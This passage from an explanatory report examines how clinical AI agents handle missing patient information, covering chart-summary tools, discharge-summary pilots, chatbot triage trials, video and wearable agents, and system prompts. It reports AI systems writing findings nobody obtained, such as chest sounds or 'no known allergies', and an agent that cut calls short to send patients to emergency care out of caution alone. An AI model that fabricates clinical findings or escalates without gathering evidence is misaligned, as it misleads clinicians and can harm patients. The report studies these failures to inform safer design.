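Splitting the record by type of data is riskier when the answer depends on a connection between types. Suppose a patient starts a diuretic, which can lower potassium, in March, and the potassium level falls in April. One model call receives the drugs and another receives the potassium results. If the first returns a list of forty drugs without dates, the final step cannot tell that the diuretic was started shortly before the fall, because it works from the calls' answers and not from the original record. Splitting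 the record by date would keep the drug and the result closer together, but it could separate the signs of a slow change, such as forgetfulness that three doctors mention years apart.

Developers can reduce the damage by having each call return dated facts with their sources and leaving the conclusions to the final step. This makes the final step's input longer, which limits how far they can take this approach. They can also run a second pass over the original passages after the first has shown which ones may be related.

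### A tool that used 5.8% of the notes

A more recent Epic tool, IP Insights, summarizes the records of hospital inpatients using only a small share of their notes. Bodanki and colleagues evaluated it across a health system with seven hospitals in a preprint from August 2026. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool produced 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters, using on average 5.8% of the patient's available notes.

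Yesil Science does not explain how the tool chose those notes. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes Inpatient Insights, apparently the same product, as analyzing "recent patient data" and highlighting important updates. If it is the same product, much of the 94% was probably left out by design. Yesil Science calls the result cherry-picking, but for a patient on the twelfth day of a stay, an update based on the last few days' notes may be what the doctor wants.

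The percentage also doesn't show how many of the useful facts were selected. For a patient with 1,000 notes, 5.8% is 58 notes. Many of the other 942 may be old, routine or copied from one another, but they may also include a note that would change the treatment. To judge the selection, researchers would have to list the facts that mattered for each patient's care and count how many were in the chosen notes. Even without that count, the 5.8% figure means that a doctor should not treat such a summary as a review of the whole chart.

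Bodanki and colleagues also built an automated detector that split each summary into single statements and checked them for hallucinations. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements across 671 summaries, or about seven of the sixty in an average summary. The detector itself makes mistakes. When the researchers compared it with physicians' judgments on 295 statements from five summaries, the two disagreed on nine (96.95% agreement). Yesil Science's description of nearly one in eight facts as "fabricated" is therefore too strong.

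That agreement is weaker evidence of the detector's accuracy than it sounds, because if 12% of statements are wrong, a detector that never flagged anything would still agree with the physicians 88% of the time. The detector and the physicians disagreed on nine of 295 statements, or about 3%. If all nine were false alarms and the same rate held for the other summaries, about a quarter of the flags would be mistaken. They could equally have been errors that the detector missed, in which case the true error rate would be higher than 11.79%. Five summaries are too few to tell which. The detector also checked only what the summaries contained, so its figure doesn't cover omissions.

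The researchers generated summaries a second time and compared 385 pairs. In 37.9% of the pairs, the two summaries had the same meaning, and 32.7% were identical word for word. A single changed statement may be enough to make a pair count as different. If a summary had sixty statements and each had a 1.6% chance of changing, about 38% of pairs would keep the same meaning. New notes may also have arrived between the two runs, in which case the summary should change. The 37.9% figure shows that two doctors can easily start from different accounts of the same patient, but it doesn't measure whether the differences would affect treatment.

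Among the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use and 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification. The 45.9% looks rather high given that an average summary had about seven flagged statements, though Yesil Science treats it as a sign of distrust.

### Tracing omissions in discharge summaries

Stanford's MedAgentBrief drafts the part of the discharge summary that recounts a patient's hospital stay. In a pilot from August to October 2025, it sent drafts every morning to the 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit, who could use, edit or ignore them. According to epocrates, the tool used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write each draft, refine it and check it for hallucinations, and it linked each statement to its source note. It started with the admission note and the latest note, then worked through the others in date order, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge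 summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*.

The results appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. Physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They judged that 88 would have had no potential for harm even without editing.

The 2% is not comparable with the 11.79% for IP Insights, because it is the share of whole summaries in which a busy doctor noticed a hallucination, while the IP Insights figure is the share of single statements that software flagged. The 25% omission figure is also uncertain, and the true rate could well be higher. Physicians commented on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they did not use, and they may have rejected some drafts because too much was missing. Kahl and colleagues add that missing information is harder to detect than a hallucination, since nothing on the page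 prompts the reader to check.

epocrates reports several causes for the omissions. Some events happened after the tool had produced its overnight draft. Some laboratory and pathology results were stored outside the notes, which were the tool's source. In other cases the information was available, but the tool had treated it as unimportant.

Each cause needs a different fix. To catch late events, the hospital can generate the draft when the doctor sits down to write, or add an update at that point. It can supply laboratory and pathology results directly instead of relying on notes to mention them. A better model, clearer instructions or more steps might help with the details treated as unimportant. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* compared the tool's multi-step process with a single prompt and found that the longer process included more of the key facts with every model tested, but at a higher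 cost.

Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes a draft summary that a physician rated as likely to cause moderate harm because of an omission. The draft reported that the patient had stopped intravenous antibiotics and started oral ones. It left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment, and that the oral antibiotics were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition.

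Everything in that draft was true, so a checker that compares each statement with the notes would find nothing wrong. But a family doctor could easily conclude that the tablets were the end of the treatment and stop them after a week, although the patient was supposed to continue. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk, so even careful readers can disagree about how much an omission matters.

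A tool that reads all the notes can also find things a doctor would miss. April Liang, one of the physicians on the study, met some long-stay patients only shortly before they went home. One draft drew attention to a patient's anemia, which had little to do with the admission but was something the patient's regular doctor needed to know about.

Stanford University reports that the hospital turned off MedAgentBrief in April 2026, ahead of a similar tool from its record supplier. The omission figures do not apply to the replacement, which may use different sources and run at a different time of day.

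### When missing information becomes a false statement

Leaving information out of the model's input is most dangerous when the agent turns the omission into a claim about the patient. For example, if the text the model receives doesn't mention an allergy, the agent may write "no known allergies" in its summary, which is often false of the patient.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of software that advises primary care clinicians in Africa, evaluators found hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 responses (3.4%). In one example, the output stated that there were no signs of dehydration, although the clinical note did not record whether anyone had checked. A clinician who trusted that line might not examine a child who needed fluids. Wael Salloum, a co-founder of a clinical AI company, told MDedge that an older generation of models had produced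 summaries listing "no known drug allergies" for patients who had allergies.

Medical writing probably encourages the error. Clinical notes are full of routine negatives such as "no fever, no rash", so a summary without them looks unfinished. A model trained on such text may write the usual phrase even when it has no information about the symptom.

Summaries can also give wrong reasons for clinical decisions. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* tested summaries of simulated primary care records. In one, the model attributed an increase in a diabetes drug to "worsening control". In fact, the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control had worsened. The error was harder to spot because the explanation was plausible.

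Bahamonde (2026), in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, argues that "unverified" does not mean false, and that a good medical note separates what someone observed from what they inferred or verified. The same caution applies to statements written by people. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, 22 physicians compared summaries written by physicians and by models for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. The models' summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but the physicians' summaries were just as likely to contain hallucinations, meaning statements that the notes did not support. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports that one possible reason is that the physicians knew things nobody had written down. An agent that corrected their summaries against the notes might delete true information.

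How much a missing mention should reassure a doctor depends on how much of the record the model received, and a simple calculation shows the difference. Suppose that 10% of patients have a penicillin allergy, that software picks 5.8% of a patient's notes at random, and that the model reports every mention it receives. If the allergy appears in *n* notes, the chance that the selection misses all of them is about 0.942ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a patient has the allergy when the model finds no mention of it is

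0.1 × 0.942ⁿ ÷ (0.1 × 0.942ⁿ + 0.9).

| Notes that mention the allergy | Chance that the selection misses them all | Chance of allergy after finding no mention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 9.5% |
| 20 | 30% | 3.3% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.6% |

Finding no mention of the allergy barely changes the original 10% if only one note would mention it, but is quite reassuring if doctors would have repeated it fifty times. Real tools do not choose notes at random, and one that prefers recent notes is even more likely to miss an old allergy that was never repeated. Some allergies are not in the record at all, so even a complete search cannot bring the risk to zero.

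An agent needs at least three possible answers to a question such as "Is this patient allergic to penicillin?" It can report that the record documents an allergy, that a clinician has documented that there is none, or that the search found no mention. If the search found no mention, the agent should also give the dates and types of data searched, for example "no mention in notes since May 2024; outside records not searched". ChatEHR's system prompt includes a similar instruction to explain that missing information may lie outside the chosen period.

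A search for recent laboratory results may return an empty list either because there are none or because the laboratory system is down. Unless the surrounding software marks the failure, even a reliable model will report that the patient has no recent results.

### Sending everything, searching or using a template

Sending the whole record is the safest way to find something that nobody thought to ask about. A narrower selection could easily have excluded the outside cancer diagnosis. An answer of "no mention" also carries more weight when the model has received the whole record. But long records take time to assemble, may need splitting, and bury important facts among trivial ones. Kahl and colleagues warn that a larger context window can introduce confusion as well as cost more. The transplant assessment shows that a model can leave out a fact that was in its input, even when the input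 is short.

Searching the record for relevant passages keeps the model's input small. One common method searches by meaning, and Stanford uses it to check ChatEHR's summaries. The checker cuts the record into passages of 500 characters, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves up to 200 passages closest in meaning to the text it is checking. These total roughly 25,000 tokens, about 3% of what an average ChatEHR session processes. Search also makes citations easy, because the retrieved passages are already identified.

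The weakness of searching is that someone, or the model, must know what to search for. The question "Is this patient allergic to penicillin?" gives the search a term to match, although it may still miss a note that the patient "came out in hives after Augmentin", a brand-name drug that contains a form of penicillin. The request "Summarize this patient" gives it almost nothing to match. An agent that searches in several rounds, as Scout does, can follow up clues, but each round adds time and expense. Scout's searches of a full history cost about nine times as much as ChatEHR's average query, so searching is not always cheaper than sending the record. This comparison is rough because the two hospitals used different models and counted different tasks. ChatEHR's engineers tried several retrieval methods early on but moved away from them to improve accuracy and speed.

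A fixed template loads the same kinds of data for every patient. Because the task does not change, a team can test the template thoroughly, predict its gaps and list them for users. Shah and colleagues recommend fixed automations where the instructions and data rarely change and staff can check the results against known answers.

Their early pilots showed that the team needed to tailor data retrieval to the task. In an ear, nose and throat clinic, a template that used one year of notes produced summaries for 29 patients, and two-thirds were usable. Another template drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses from the measurements, drugs and results recorded during the shift, and an eighth of those were usable. A template also omits the same kinds of data for every patient, so one that leaves out pathology reports will do so even for a patient whose biopsy has just shown cancer.

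Few studies directly compare long-context models with versions that use retrieval, and their results date quickly. Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on long clinical records, but they used open models that predate the later releases of 2025 and are a poor guide to current models. The choice between the two approaches therefore has to rest mainly on the task and on what happens if the agent misses something.

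For most clinical agents, it makes sense to combine a fixed core of data with search. The core should always reach the model and contain allergies, current drugs, active diagnoses, recent results and any limits the patient has placed on treatment. Search can then add the history relevant to the question. When the question is whether something has ever happened, the agent should go through the whole available record if there is time, and otherwise state which part it covered. An emergency doctor who needs an answer in ten seconds may reasonably accept a shorter search if the output shows where it stopped.

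## Getting missing information from patients, staff and devices

When an agent cannot find information in the record, someone may still know it or be able to find it out. The patient may remember that penicillin once gave her hives, and a nurse can look at a leg. The agent can ask the patient or a clinician, request a measurement such as a blood test, or read a sensor. It can also escalate, which means saying that it cannot tell and handing the case to a human.

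Whether to ask the patient, ask staff or take a measurement depends mostly on who or what can provide the information. Only the patient can say how much something hurts, while a nurse in the room is a better source on whether the patient looks ill. Each request also places a burden on someone. A nurse who gets a message about every blank field will soon stop reading them, and a blood test takes time and requires a needle stick. Each answer or result should enter the record with its source and time. "Patient says she has no fever" and "temperature 36.8°C at 21:10" are different facts, and a summary can easily turn both into "no fever".

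### What people leave out when they ask a chatbot

A large randomized trial from Oxford found that asking the patient, which looks like the easiest way to get missing information, still leaves much of it out. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten written medical scenarios to act out. Participants chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups had help from a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

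When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models identified at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversation with participants, the same models identified one in only 66% to 73% of cases, and the participants' own final answers included one less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants who used the models, which implies a success rate somewhat under half.

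Information was lost both from the person to the model and from the model to the person, and the two losses were roughly similar in size. Better questions from the chatbot would address only the first. If perfect interviewing had brought the models back up to 94.9%, but people had still taken up about half of what they were told, about 48% of them would have identified a relevant condition. That is roughly what the control group achieved without a chatbot. The estimate could be too low, because people might trust advice more after a good interview.

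The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases. Participants with chatbots did so in at most 44.2%, about the same as the control group. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

To see what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The scenario included all three facts, and the model could probably have obtained them by asking three short questions. Others asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the model towards one explanation. One participant deliberately withheld information to test whether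 the model's suggestions were right.

Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words, including a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but the messages did differ, since only the first person said that the headache had come on suddenly. This omission explains the bad advice, but a doctor would have asked the second person how the headache began, and would have worried even without knowing the answer, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can mean meningitis.

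The models also made mistakes with information they had. Twice they gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the person supplied more detail. They also twice focused on a single unimportant term, which in one case was "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended calling both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

People also had trouble choosing among the conditions the models suggested. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of those were right. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 38.7% were right, barely better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. An agent that gives a worried person three possible diagnoses leaves the hardest step, choosing between them, to the person least able to do it. It would probably help more to give one clear instruction and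 then check that the person has understood it.

The participants were healthy people acting out common conditions for £2.25, and real pain or fear might make someone describe symptoms better or worse.

### What newer systems change

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now well out of date. Current models have far more medical knowledge, but a lack of knowledge was not what limited these conversations. Bean and colleagues found that scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people did with a model's help. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Testing with simulated patients instead of people did not work either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and the scenarios that were hard for them differed from those that were hard for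 people.

The 2026 studies of newer systems test different things, so they show only indirectly whether the problem has shrunk. One evaluated ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced in January 2026 and which can draw on a user's medical records and wellness apps. Advisory Board (2026) reported that the system under-triaged more than half of medical emergencies, recommending less urgent care than they needed. According to *ChatGPT Health 'under-triaged' half of medical emergencies in a new study*, it correctly triaged every emergency with unmistakable symptoms, such as stroke, but did badly on cases such as impending respiratory failure, where the danger was still building.

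OpenAI objected that the study judged a single response to each scenario, whereas it designed the chatbot for people to ask follow-up questions and add context. This is a reasonable objection because one extra fact can change the right answer. But people in the Oxford trial could send as many messages as they wanted, and information was still lost. Users' follow-up questions help only if they bring out the relevant facts, and patients often don't know which facts are relevant.

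A study in which Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, took histories from 98 real clinic patients had a more encouraging result. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study in October. Physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026). The study took place at one hospital, had no comparison group, and received funding from Google's parent company. Even with no stops in 98 chats, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, which would mean many stops in a busy health system.

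When an agent takes a history for a doctor, the patient doesn't have to pick a diagnosis from a list, which avoids much of the second loss in the Oxford trial. In heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, Kerstin Denecke of the Bern University of Applied Sciences goes further, arguing that a medical chatbot should take a structured history, reliably recognize emergencies and be open about its limits, but should not try to make a diagnosis.

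### Hearing and seeing the patient

When patients type their answers, they leave out whatever they don't think to type. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this a live video call can recover. The system it tested, Google DeepMind's AI co-clinician, consists of two language models. One, the Talker, speaks with the patient and watches the video. The other, the Planner, keeps a list of symptoms, possible diagnoses and unanswered questions, and tells the Talker what to ask or examine next.

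Ten resident doctors played the patients in 20 scenarios. They followed scripts, revealing some facts only if asked and showing some physical signs only if asked to make the right movement. They presented each scenario to AI co-clinician, the same system without its Planner, OpenAI's voice model GPT-Realtime and one of three primary care doctors, making 120 calls in total. They scored each call against a checklist written for that scenario.

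| Checklist area | Doctors | AI co-clinician | GPT-Realtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical examination | 73% | 51% | 18% |
| Warning signs of serious illness | 87% | 67% | 20% |
| Choosing how urgently the patient needs care | 92% | 92% | 55% |

AI systems have only recently become able to examine patients over video. AI co-clinician watched a patient use an inhaler, noticed that the patient had not shaken it and was holding it too far from the mouth, and coached the patient in the correct technique. It also guided a patient with gallbladder disease to press under the right ribs while breathing in. The patient's breath caught, a classic bedside sign of an inflamed gallbladder.

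The system also made specific mistakes. During an eye examination, it told the patient to "follow my finger". When a patient with pancreatitis pointed to the navel, the system thought the pain was higher up, which affected its later questions. In the depression case, it did not properly ask about self-harm. It also sometimes reported findings that nobody had obtained, such as chest sounds when no one had listened to the chest. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues call this "contextual completion". A system working from text makes the same kind of error when it writes "no signs of dehydration" and the note does not mention dehydration. A programmer can guard against this by requiring the system to link every examination finding to a moment in the recording.

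The system matched the doctors in judging urgency even though it missed more warning signs, possibly because it sent people to hospital readily. In the unstable angina case, it routinely cut the conversation short and insisted that the patient go to the emergency room. That is the right advice for unstable angina, but an agent can give it out of caution alone, without gathering the evidence, and the same habit would send people to emergency departments who don't need to be there.

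The Planner clearly mattered, because the version without it scored lower in every area. The actors found that version's calls quicker and more likely to leave most of the work to an in-person doctor. This is good evidence that an agent asks better questions when something tracks which information is still missing, but weaker evidence about ordinary patients. The actors were doctors, who know how to describe pain usefully, and they knew when they were talking to a human doctor, which could have affected their scores. DeepMind's own summary, *Enabling a new model for healthcare with AI co-clinician* (Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli, 2026), reports that the system beat the doctors in 19 of 140 comparisons, tied in 49 and lost in 72.

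A telephone agent that processes the audio itself can pick up slurred speech, a cough or a caller stopping for breath mid-sentence, but a transcript may omit all of these. Because the agent receives only sound, it cannot see a rash, a swollen leg or the caller pointing to a sore spot, and has to ask about them. The telephone does reach people whom typed chat excludes, including those with poor sight or limited literacy.

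Photographs fill part of that gap. In the video study, GPT-Realtime could not take in continuous video and had to request single frames, so its set-up was close to a phone call with photographs. It scored low, but it was also a different model and had no Planner, so we cannot tell how much the still images contributed. Whatever the model, a photograph of a rash cannot show whether the spots fade under pressure, which matters because spots that don't fade can be a sign of meningitis with blood poisoning. A second photograph, taken through a drinking glass pressed against the skin, can show this if the agent asks for one.

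Ambient documentation software, often called a scribe, listens to the whole visit, but its microphone picks up only sound. If a doctor presses on an abdomen and finds it soft, the draft note will omit the finding unless the doctor says it aloud. A scribe with a camera could record the doctor pressing and the patient wincing, but not what the doctor's hand felt. Unlike an agent that reads the chart the next morning, a scribe can point out missing information while the patient is still in the room. If the draft shows no examination of the legs, for example, the doctor can fill the gap in a minute.

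### What a wristband adds

Wearables take measurements when no clinician is present. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google system that combines Fitbit data with blood tests and the user's own answers. One component writes and runs code to analyze the measurements, a second interprets them medically, and a third coaches the user.

Before answering a question from such data, an agent has to check whether the device recorded enough. The ordinary Gemini model almost never planned this check, scoring 5.3% on that part of the experts' marking scheme. The specialized component scored 66.5%, which is still low for a basic precaution. The task would be harder in real life, because the researchers had already excluded users who wore their devices too little or too unreliably. Gaps in wearable data may also carry information, since someone who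 takes off a watch for three days may be in hospital, or may just be charging it or have lost interest in it.

The system also wrote health summaries for 30 people from their wearable data, laboratory results and questionnaires. In the safety review, experts judged that 83% had minimal or no potential for harm, 15% could cause mild harm and 2% could cause moderate to severe harm. The combined 17% is high for summaries that people might read without a doctor involved, but the sample was small and the Gemini 2 models used are now old. The experts were also rating potential harm rather than counting people who were harmed.

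In a separate test on 2,000 cases from real users, who described their symptoms in their own words, the system's first diagnosis was right 46.1% of the time. Heydari and colleagues describe the system as a wellness prototype that should not diagnose or decide how urgently someone needs care. It took an average of 205 seconds to produce each reply, which would be too slow for emergencies.

A wearable is most useful to a clinical agent when it is used to answer a narrow question. A resting pulse of 104 is worth knowing about in someone whose pulse is usually 62, and a clinic visit would not have supplied that baseline. The device cannot show why the pulse is up, but the agent can take a few seconds to ask whether the person has just climbed the stairs, which may explain the rise.

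### Deciding whether the evidence is enough

An agent eventually has to stop collecting information and either answer or escalate. The simplest way to decide is to ask the model how sure it is, but this works badly. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a model rated its confidence from 0 to 1 and gave more than 60% of cases either 0.95 or 1.0. When so many cases have the same score, a hospital cannot use the scores to pick out the less certain half for a doctor to review.

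Their alternative hides the diagnosis while the evidence is rated, so that a persuasive argument for a wrong answer can't raise the rating. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, first questions a simulated patient, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. The software then removes the diagnosis and the model's reasoning, leaving only the history, examination findings, laboratory results and scans. The same model then rates whether this evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis, on five levels from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient".

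The software does not use the model's written reply. It reads the probability that the model assigns to each of the five levels, corrects for the model's habit of favoring some levels even when the input is blank, and takes the average. The levels count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the corrected probabilities were 2%, 3%, 10%, 35% and 50%, the score would be

0.03 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.82.

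In this way each of the 551 cases in the first test got a different score, so the software could rank them all.

Before using the score, a hospital would test it on up to 300 of its own cases with known diagnoses. It would accept the diagnoses in the better-scoring half without review, provided it could be 95% confident that at least 95% of them were right. With 150 accepted cases, at most three diagnoses could be wrong. If the cases failed this test, the agent would run each consultation five times and accept only the diagnoses on which the runs agreed. If that also failed, every case would go to a clinician.

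The results depended heavily on the kind of case:

| Cases | Accuracy across all cases | Accuracy in the better-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| 551 with seven common acute conditions | 84.0% | 98.9% |
| 599 with acute abdominal pain | 81.5% | 96.7% |
| 274 from many specialties | 48.2% | 55.5% |
| 181 with liver cancer, full evidence | 92.3% | 98.9% |
| The same 181 without any scans | 79.0% | 84.6% |

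For the common acute conditions, the method did as well as running every consultation five times, with about a fifth of the computation. It also sent 96.6% of the wrong diagnoses to a clinician. For abdominal pain, accuracy in the accepted half was not far enough above 95% to be safe, and running each consultation five times raised it to 99.0%.

The score cannot detect when the model misreads sufficient evidence, as happened in one abdominal case. The patient had gallstones with an acutely inflamed gallbladder, and the ultrasound was ambiguous. The evidence had a high score of 0.853, but in the first of five runs the model misread the ultrasound and diagnosed a passing attack of gallstone pain. It read the same ultrasound correctly in the other four. Repeating the run can often correct this kind of error.

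Repeated runs do not help when the evidence is missing. With full records, the accepted half of the liver cancer group contained one wrong diagnosis in 91. When the researchers removed all the scans, it contained 14 wrong diagnoses, and repeated runs tended to make the same mistakes. The score ranks cases against each other, so half of them pass even if every one lacks a scan. In these simulations, the trial on known cases before launch nearly always caught this problem. A hospital whose scan feed failed after launch would need a separate check that scans were arriving.

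A better model helps, but not always enough. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the small model with a much stronger one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on the cases from many specialties, accuracy in the accepted half rose from 55.5% to 86.1%. About one in seven diagnoses in that half was still wrong. The simulated patients also answered from written records, so these tests did not cover patients who forget to mention where it hurts.

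Another shortcoming of the score, for an agent that talks to patients, is that it gives the likelihood that the evidence is sufficient but doesn't identify what is missing. The agent can identify this by checking what it has against a list of findings relevant to the task. For each missing finding, it can then work out whether any possible answer would change what happens next, and skip the question if none would.

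### A caller with abdominal pain

Suppose a 31-year-old woman phones her clinic at 9 p.m. and tells its voice agent that her stomach has hurt since the morning. The agent has no camera, but it can read her record, which lists no operations and no current drugs.

The agent first asks about danger signs, one at a time, because a caller who hears five symptoms in one question may answer only the last. She has not fainted, she can speak in full sentences, and she has not vomited blood or passed black stools. When the agent asks whether she could be pregnant, she says she doesn't think so. Recording "not pregnant" from that answer would be careless, so the agent asks when her last period began, and she works out that it was about six weeks ago. The agent then asks her to put one finger where the pain is worst and describe the spot. She says it is low on the right, a few centimeters in from the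 hip bone.

Low abdominal pain in someone who may be pregnant can mean a pregnancy growing outside the womb, which can cause fatal bleeding. It could also be appendicitis or something harmless. The agent can't rule out the first two by asking questions over the telephone, so it calls the on-call nurse and tells the caller it is doing so.

Further questions should not delay the call, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the clinic wants anyone with more than a 2% chance of an emergency to see a doctor that night, and her chance is 15%. If she can cough without pain, that might multiply the odds by 0.3 and lower her chance to about 5%, so she would still need to see a doctor. The same is true of any answer too weak to bring the risk below the threshold.

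While the nurse's phone rings, the agent can use the time to collect what the nurse will want to know.

| What a doctor would check at the bedside | What the caller can supply | What she cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Where the abdomen is tender | The spot she points to, described from the navel and hip bone; whether the pain has moved | What another person finds by pressing |
| Irritation of the abdominal lining | Whether coughing or a jolt in the car sharpens the pain | Whether the muscles tighten under a doctor's hand |
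| Temperature and pulse | Readings from a thermometer and a watch | Blood pressure, unless she owns a cuff |
| How ill she looks | A description of her color and sweating from someone with her | An experienced clinician's impression |
| Pregnancy | The date of her last period; a home test if she has one | Where the pregnancy is, which usually takes an ultrasound scan |
| Inflammation in the blood | Nothing | A laboratory result |

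The agent's message to the nurse should include only what it knows: the caller reports pain that began near the navel, moved to the lower right and worsens with coughing; her temperature was 37.9°C on a home thermometer at 21:10; her last period was about six weeks ago; she has not taken a pregnancy test; and nobody has examined her abdomen. Although the pain and temperature fit appendicitis, the agent should not add "tender in the lower right abdomen", because nobody has pressed there.

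Other answers would have required a different response. If she had fainted, or if the pain had been sudden and severe, the agent should have told her to call an ambulance, and given her the number for the country she was in, before asking anything else. If the ache had been mild and fading, with none of the danger signs and no chance of pregnancy, the agent could reasonably have told her which changes should make her call back and arranged to ring her in the morning. If she had been too drowsy or confused to answer, the agent would have had almost no evidence, which alone would have been reason to bring in a human at once.

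The nurse tells the patient to go to the emergency department. Before the call ends, the agent asks the patient to say in her own words what she will do and how she will get there. She says she will see how she feels in the morning, so the agent puts the nurse back on the line.

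## Writing the instructions and setting alert thresholds

The voice agent rang the nurse because the clinic had decided that a 2% chance of an emergency was too high to leave until morning. If the clinic had chosen 10%, the same model could have told a caller with a 5% risk to wait. People make many such choices when they configure an agent, and they write most of these choices as ordinary sentences in a system prompt.

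Two organizations have published their prompts. Stanford printed ChatEHR's system prompt in an appendix, and *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts for AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi.

One of Penda's cases shows how the same model could give different answers under the two sets of instructions. A child of two and a half came in vomiting, and the clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis. The blood count also showed anemia, which the clinician had not listed. AI Consult raised a red alert, and the clinician added iron deficiency anemia to the diagnoses. ChatEHR's instructions confine the model to what the record contains, so if a doctor had asked it for the child's diagnoses before that correction, it would probably have given only "tonsillitis".

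### ChatEHR: answers from the record only

ChatEHR's prompt has fewer than 300 words. The model must answer "based solely on the notes provided for a single patient". It must not make up information, use knowledge from outside the notes or fill gaps with assumptions. When it quotes, it must keep the original abbreviations so that it doesn't expand them wrongly. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. The reader then has to work out which one the writer meant.

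If the answer is missing, the model must mention that it may lie outside the chosen time range, and it can offer related findings from the same patient. But the prompt doesn't mention the types of data, which users also choose. If a biopsy is in another hospital's files, a doctor who forgot to include outside records might search further back in time instead of adding them.

The ban on outside knowledge lets a reader or a program check every statement against the chart. Stanford's own checker works this way, and it would count a correct statement from a textbook as unsupported. But the ban is a disadvantage when a doctor asks for more than retrieval. Suppose the record lists simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and the doctor asks whether anything in it is a reason not to prescribe clarithromycin, an antibiotic. The two drugs together can cause severe muscle damage, but no note mentions this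 because nobody has yet prescribed both. A model that followed the prompt strictly would list the patient's drugs without a warning, and the doctor could take that as reassurance.

The prompt is also inconsistent on this point, because it gives the model the job of "interpreting" the data. Nobody can interpret a potassium level of 6.1 without knowing what a normal level is. The model probably uses some medical knowledge anyway, and the doctor can't tell how much. A better rule might allow outside knowledge but require the model to put it under a separate heading. The hospital would then need a second source, such as a drug database, to check that part of the answer.

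Shah and colleagues chose this prompt because it had the highest total score of three candidates. They wrote five questions on diagnostic reasoning, interpretation of findings and management, and ran each question on 10 patients' records with each candidate, which produced 150 responses. One physician gave a response 1 point if it was accurate and complete, 0.5 if incomplete or of limited use, and 0 if wrong or unhelpful.

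A test of this size can expose a prompt that makes the model refuse half the questions, but it is too small for finer comparisons. Suppose rerunning the same prompt changed each response's score with a standard deviation of 0.2. If three identical prompts were tested, the highest and lowest totals would then typically differ by about 2.4 points out of 50 by chance alone. Shah and colleagues don't give the totals, so the winning margin may have been no larger than that.

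Rare failures are even harder to find. If 2% of responses contain a dangerous error, a test of 50 responses has a 36% chance of missing it (0.98⁵⁰), yet the error would occur about 460 times in ChatEHR's first 23,000 sessions, assuming one response per session. Also, none of the three question topics directly tests what the model does when the record lacks the answer. The test was a reasonable way to pick a starting prompt, but it provides almost no evidence that the prompt is safe.

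Later monitoring, which provides better evidence, found an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per ChatEHR summary, although the prompt forbids invention. When Shah and colleagues reviewed errors from the pilot, most involved the order of events, numerical values, who had done what, or the general purpose of a patient's care. The prompt has no rule about any of these. Telling a model not to make things up does little to stop it from reporting Monday's potassium as Tuesday's, but requiring a date with every result would at least make that mistake easier to see.

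### AI Consult: five prompts for one visit

Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship year. In an earlier version of AI Consult, the clinical officer had to click a button to get feedback, and the tool was used in only about 60% of visits. The version from January 2025 runs automatically whenever the clinician leaves an important field in the record. Each stage of the visit has its own system prompt.

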